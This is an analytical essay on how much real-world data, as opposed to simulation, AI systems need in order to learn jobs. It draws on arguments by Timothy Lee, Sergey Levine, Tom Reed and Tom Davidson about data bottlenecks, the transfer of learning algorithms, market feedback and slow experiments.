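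Nobody has measured f for a whole occupation, because experiments cover only single tasks such as walking or pushing a puck. Waymo's 2021 mileage included 1,000 simulated miles for every real one. That would put f at about 0.1% for driving, but only if every simulated mile replaced a real one. A job also mixes many tasks, and the ones that need the most real practice limit how fast it can be learned. Suppose a job consists of 100 skills that take equally long to learn. If 90 of them need no real practice and the other 10 can be learned only through real practice, f is 10%, and simulation can make learning the job at most ten times faster.

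Much of the argument about how quickly AI will change the economy is really about how small f can get.

### Real data first

Timothy Lee, the journalist behind Understanding AI, expects it to stay large for hard problems. He was replying to a reader who argued that an AI could simulate the world and practise in it, as AlphaZero did with chess, because the world follows the rules of physics much as chess follows its own rules.

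Lee's example is a rocket. No computer can simulate one atom by atom, so the simulator's builders have to decide what to leave out, and they need to know how rockets fail to decide well. Someone may order a part that can't take the heat or forget a step in the pre-launch checklist. Engineers may overlook how fuel sloshes in the tank, which may push the rocket off course. If they understand a failure well enough to simulate it, they can probably avoid it in the real rocket, while any failure they haven't thought of will be missing from the simulator too.

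This argument is strong for the checklist but weaker for the fuel. Sloshing follows from the equations of fluid motion, so a simulator would reveal it even if nobody had thought of it, as long as the builders didn't save computing by modelling the fuel as a solid weight. With more computing, a simulator can uncover failures that follow from known physics. But nobody can work out from the laws of physics who ordered the wrong part, so uncovering failures that begin with people's mistakes requires records of what people actually do.

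Lee's evidence about Waymo is out of date, but the rocket argument doesn't depend on it. The undated article cites mileage from 2021 and describes a driverless service that didn't yet use freeways.

Even if simulators always need real data first, they may not need much. Less than four minutes of recordings were enough to correct the simulated motors of the four-legged robot ANYmal. But in Lee's hardest case, a government planning an invasion in simulation would need to know the enemy's troop numbers, secret weapons and morale, and it couldn't run trial invasions to find out.

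Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher and co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a system can't learn more about the world from experience it creates for itself. It can use that experience to rehearse and to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently. But information about the world has to come from outside, either from a person who writes down the equations or from recordings used to train a learned simulator.

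AlphaZero went from making random moves to beating Stockfish through practice games that gave it no information beyond the rules. The rules already determined which moves were good, and AlphaZero only had to work out which ones. So Levine's principle limits what a system can know, such as how slippery a particular floor is, but not how skilled it can become at using what it knows.

Levine expects robot models to make better use of simulation once they have learned a lot from real data, as language models did with synthetic text. He compares a trainee pilot, who uses a flight simulator to learn what will matter in a real plane, with someone who just wants to win a flying game. A model trained on a mixture of data can't distinguish the real task from the rest, so it optimizes for all of it. According to the podcast Automated, he thinks the next phase of robotics will depend on collecting the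 right real data and on systems that improve through deployment. His company has a stake in this view because it trains robots on real demonstrations.

A reader commenting on an essay by Levine reasonably objected that a tennis player can do most of the practice with drills and then move on to strong opponents. The useful question is therefore how much real-world practice a robot needs. Such practice also seems to be getting cheaper, judging by Levine's figures. The research robot he used in 2014 cost $400,000, whereas each arm at his company now costs about $3,000. A lab could buy over 130 of these arms for the price of the old robot and collect data from all of them at once.

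### Work that nobody has recorded

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy organisation GovAI, thinks the missing data is a bigger obstacle than either Lee or Levine suggests. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI systems become good at what they practise and that little of this carries over to other tasks. He points to models that could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but lose at tic-tac-toe. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

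Reed says that for most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the work step by step. Training on that is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Code is the big exception, because the work itself is text. Needing a thousand times less data doesn't help an AI learn a job for which no such records exist.

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson imagines collecting data from 1,000 people in each job, who would record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras. After four months, an AI would have about 300 years of experience of each job. He accepts that this wouldn't work for skills specific to one person's role, which the AI would have to learn by shadowing that person.

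The arithmetic is right, but the 300 years would consist of four-month recordings rather than whole careers, which is too short to show how some decisions turn out. A manager who hires someone in the first week may not know for a year whether it was a good choice. A problem that comes up once in 1,000 working years also has about a 74% chance of not appearing in the recordings. Like the motorway recordings, these would not show what would have happened if people had acted differently.

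An AI can still practice in a simulator trained on recordings, as Dreamer 4 did, but that practice would also lack rare problems and results that take a long time to appear.

Companies may also refuse to share their data, since it often gives them an edge over competitors. Davidson thinks AI companies could pay far more than the data earns its owners now, or train a separate AI for each company and promise not to use it anywhere else. He admits that employees may resist being replaced and that firms adopt new technology slowly. He guesses that AI would automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a "software intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing many more chips.

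Reed expects it to take longer. The online magazine Transformer, in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, asked him about a plan like Davidson's in which every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wears a camera. He replied that gathering enough data to begin would take months, the first attempt wouldn't work, and people would need time to learn how to use this new kind of data. He thinks such delays would add several years. Neither man bases his figure on a measurement. Davidson calls his a guess, and the delays Reed lists could be short or long.

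People also need time to prepare simulated practice. According to Reed, the company Mechanize describes one engineer spending a week on each training environment to fix one weakness in a leading model. If a model had 500 such weaknesses at a job, fixing them would take one engineer about ten years, or 50 engineers ten weeks. More engineers help only if they know the job. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments that train models to resist malicious instructions, told Transformer that the number of top experts available to hire is limited. Davidson expects AI systems to take over much of this work, including designing the environments and writing the tests.

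### Do learning algorithms transfer?

Davidson's most important argument is that future AI will need far less data. He grants that trained networks transfer badly. For example, a network that has learned chess can't play Go. But he says learning algorithms transfer very well. AlphaZero's algorithm learned three different games, and the Transformer, a network design developed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, the human brain can learn string theory, though it evolved among hunters on the savanna.

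So he proposes that AI systems develop a *sample-efficient* learner, one that needs few examples, by practising on digital tasks. They would test it on different digital tasks and a few real ones, and keep improving it until it works on those too. They could then use it to learn real jobs from about as much experience as a person needs, or less. If this works, f becomes small without a more realistic simulator.

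AlphaZero is good evidence that an algorithm can work in more than one domain. Silver and colleagues used the same settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, apart from the amount of random exploration. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, calls this surprising because earlier strong chess and shogi programs relied on methods specific to each game.

AlphaZero isn't evidence that sample efficiency transfers. Each game required a separate network, which started from scratch and played between 21 and 44 million matches with perfect rules. The ability to learn from an almost unlimited supply of perfect practice carried over between games, but a real job doesn't offer that supply.

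AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that came before AlphaZero, rotated and mirrored each position to get eight training examples from one. This works because the rules of Go are the same in every direction. In chess, pawns move only forward, so Silver and colleagues had to drop this way of saving data for AlphaZero.

I think the problem in this example is general, because a learner can manage with few examples only by assuming something about what it will find. If it assumes a straight line, two points are enough, but if the truth is a curve, it will be confidently wrong. For example, a learner that developed in simulators where drag is proportional to speed would need only one measurement to estimate a real vehicle's drag, but it would misjudge the drag at most other speeds. Tests on other digital tasks wouldn't expose the false assumption if those tasks shared it.

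The other two examples also have gaps. The Transformer design works on many kinds of data, but it needs a great deal of each, and Davidson describes today's algorithms as very data-hungry. The human brain is sample-efficient, but it evolved in the physical world and later proved able to handle abstract problems, whereas Davidson's learner would have to move from digital tasks to physical ones.

Evolution had real problems to select on, and Reed also doubts that AI systems in a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms is better without them. Davidson replies that AI companies will have some real tasks for testing and, unlike evolution, will be aiming for transfer from the start. This is a good reply, but it means the process again needs real trials. If each trial takes a month and each new version of the learner builds on the last result, at most twelve versions a year are possible.

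On a small scale, a way of learning has already transferred from simulation to reality. OpenAI's robot hand did much worse without its memory, which suggests it had learned in simulation how to adjust to a real block. But it had practised adjusting only to differences the engineers had thought to include. A learner that practised on thousands of very different digital tasks might adapt much more widely, but none of Davidson's examples tests this. To test it properly, researchers would need to develop a learner on digital tasks alone, give it an unfamiliar physical job, and check whether it needed fewer real examples than existing methods do.

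Someone also has to find such a learner. Reed thinks language models have improved mostly through better data and only a little through better algorithms. Davidson concedes that it is unclear how much more sample-efficient their training has become. He also hopes for progress from other routes, such as models that learn on the job from what is in their memory, or entirely new methods that AI systems discover by searching in parallel.

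Davidson also expects delays. When AI systems invent new techniques, the next models will have no textbooks or old code to learn them from. Once the training data is as good as the best human work, improving it further will be harder. He would be surprised if these problems made the software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. He is less confident about the stage before it, and says a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research.

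### What customers want

Reed's most original argument is about markets. Nobody knows whether people will buy a new product until they have the chance to buy it, because the data doesn't exist until they choose. An AI in a data centre therefore can't simulate that data, however intelligent the AI is. Reed traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek.

His example is a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the other players wreck it within minutes. This shows that planning alone isn't enough, but also that the missing information can arrive quickly, so a fast learner would start adjusting in the first few minutes.

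So Reed is right that some of the learning has to happen in the market, but it doesn't follow that this learning has to be slow. Suppose 2% of the visitors to an online shop buy something, and a new design would raise this to 2.2%. A reliable comparison takes about 80,000 visitors for each design. A shop with 160,000 visitors a day has its answer in a day, while a shop with 1,000 a day waits more than five months. Better learning algorithms can't shorten the wait much, because the uncertainty comes from the visitors. They can only help the shop choose more promising designs to test. For a new car, the answer may take years, because the manufacturer has to build it first.

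Human companies face the same waits, so an AI that had to launch products to find out what people want could still outdo them if it learned more from each launch. But it couldn't finish learning before it left the data centre, which is Reed's main claim.

### Processes that keep their own pace

Both sides accept that some experiments have to happen one after another. Transformer gives the example of a medicine that slows ageing, where an AI might have to wait 60 years for the result. A more efficient learner needs fewer experiments, but it can't make patients age faster. If each experiment takes a year and its design depends on the one before, ten experiments take ten years, and an AI that needed only three would still take three years.

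A simulator that correlates well with reality can reduce the number of real trials needed, as the formula 1/(1 − ρ²) showed, but each remaining trial takes as long as before. Researchers can sometimes shorten a trial by measuring an early sign, such as a change in the blood, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. This also requires real data, to check at least once that the early sign predicts the final result.

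Safety also slows some learning. Transformer cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's study of self-driving cars, which attributes the cars' decades of development partly to safety. While a chess program can lose a million games as it learns, a car company can't accept even a few serious crashes, so it has to test each new version cautiously before the next one can learn from it.

Spending money can shorten some of these waits but not others. A company can buy more robots, record more workers or show a new design to more shoppers, but it can't speed up a pregnancy or a growing season. Estimates of how quickly AI could learn a job should therefore consider how long the slowest feedback takes, as well as how much data the job requires.

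### Proofs, code and laundry

In mathematics and programming, f can be close to zero. An AI system can generate a huge number of problems, attempt them all, and train on the answers that pass a check. A proof checker, for example, runs at computer speed and has no reality gap. Checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so the system can produce correct examples of things it could previously do only occasionally. According to Transformer, this seems to work fairly well at filling gaps in what models can do.

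This fits the fast progress of AI in these two fields, but it isn't the only explanation. Reed points out that code was already plentiful online, and that AI companies use the code their models write, so they quickly find out what works. We therefore can't tell how much of the progress in coding comes from checkable practice and how much from having so much code to copy. Coding practice also differs from real work, since automatic tests pass many patches that maintainers would reject.

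Robots learn very differently. Levine told Patel that his company's models learned by imitating real demonstrations, because trial and error takes far too long for a robot that starts out knowing nothing. One of the company's laundry-folding robots accidentally picked up two T-shirts and put the second back in the bin when it got in the way. Nobody had set out to teach it that, but what it knew about cloth came from real cloth rather than a simulation.

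Walking is an exception because it depends mainly on the robot's own body and the ground. Engineers can measure the body and vary the ground in simulation, so Seo and colleagues could train walking in 15 minutes and needed real tests only to find what the simulator got wrong.

Suppose a robot folds one T-shirt a minute and works around the clock. A thousand such robots would need almost two years to fold a billion T-shirts. An AI can make a billion attempts at a simulated game much sooner. A simulator that modeled cloth well enough could do the same for folding, though an AI that needed only a few hundred T-shirts to learn wouldn't need a simulator.
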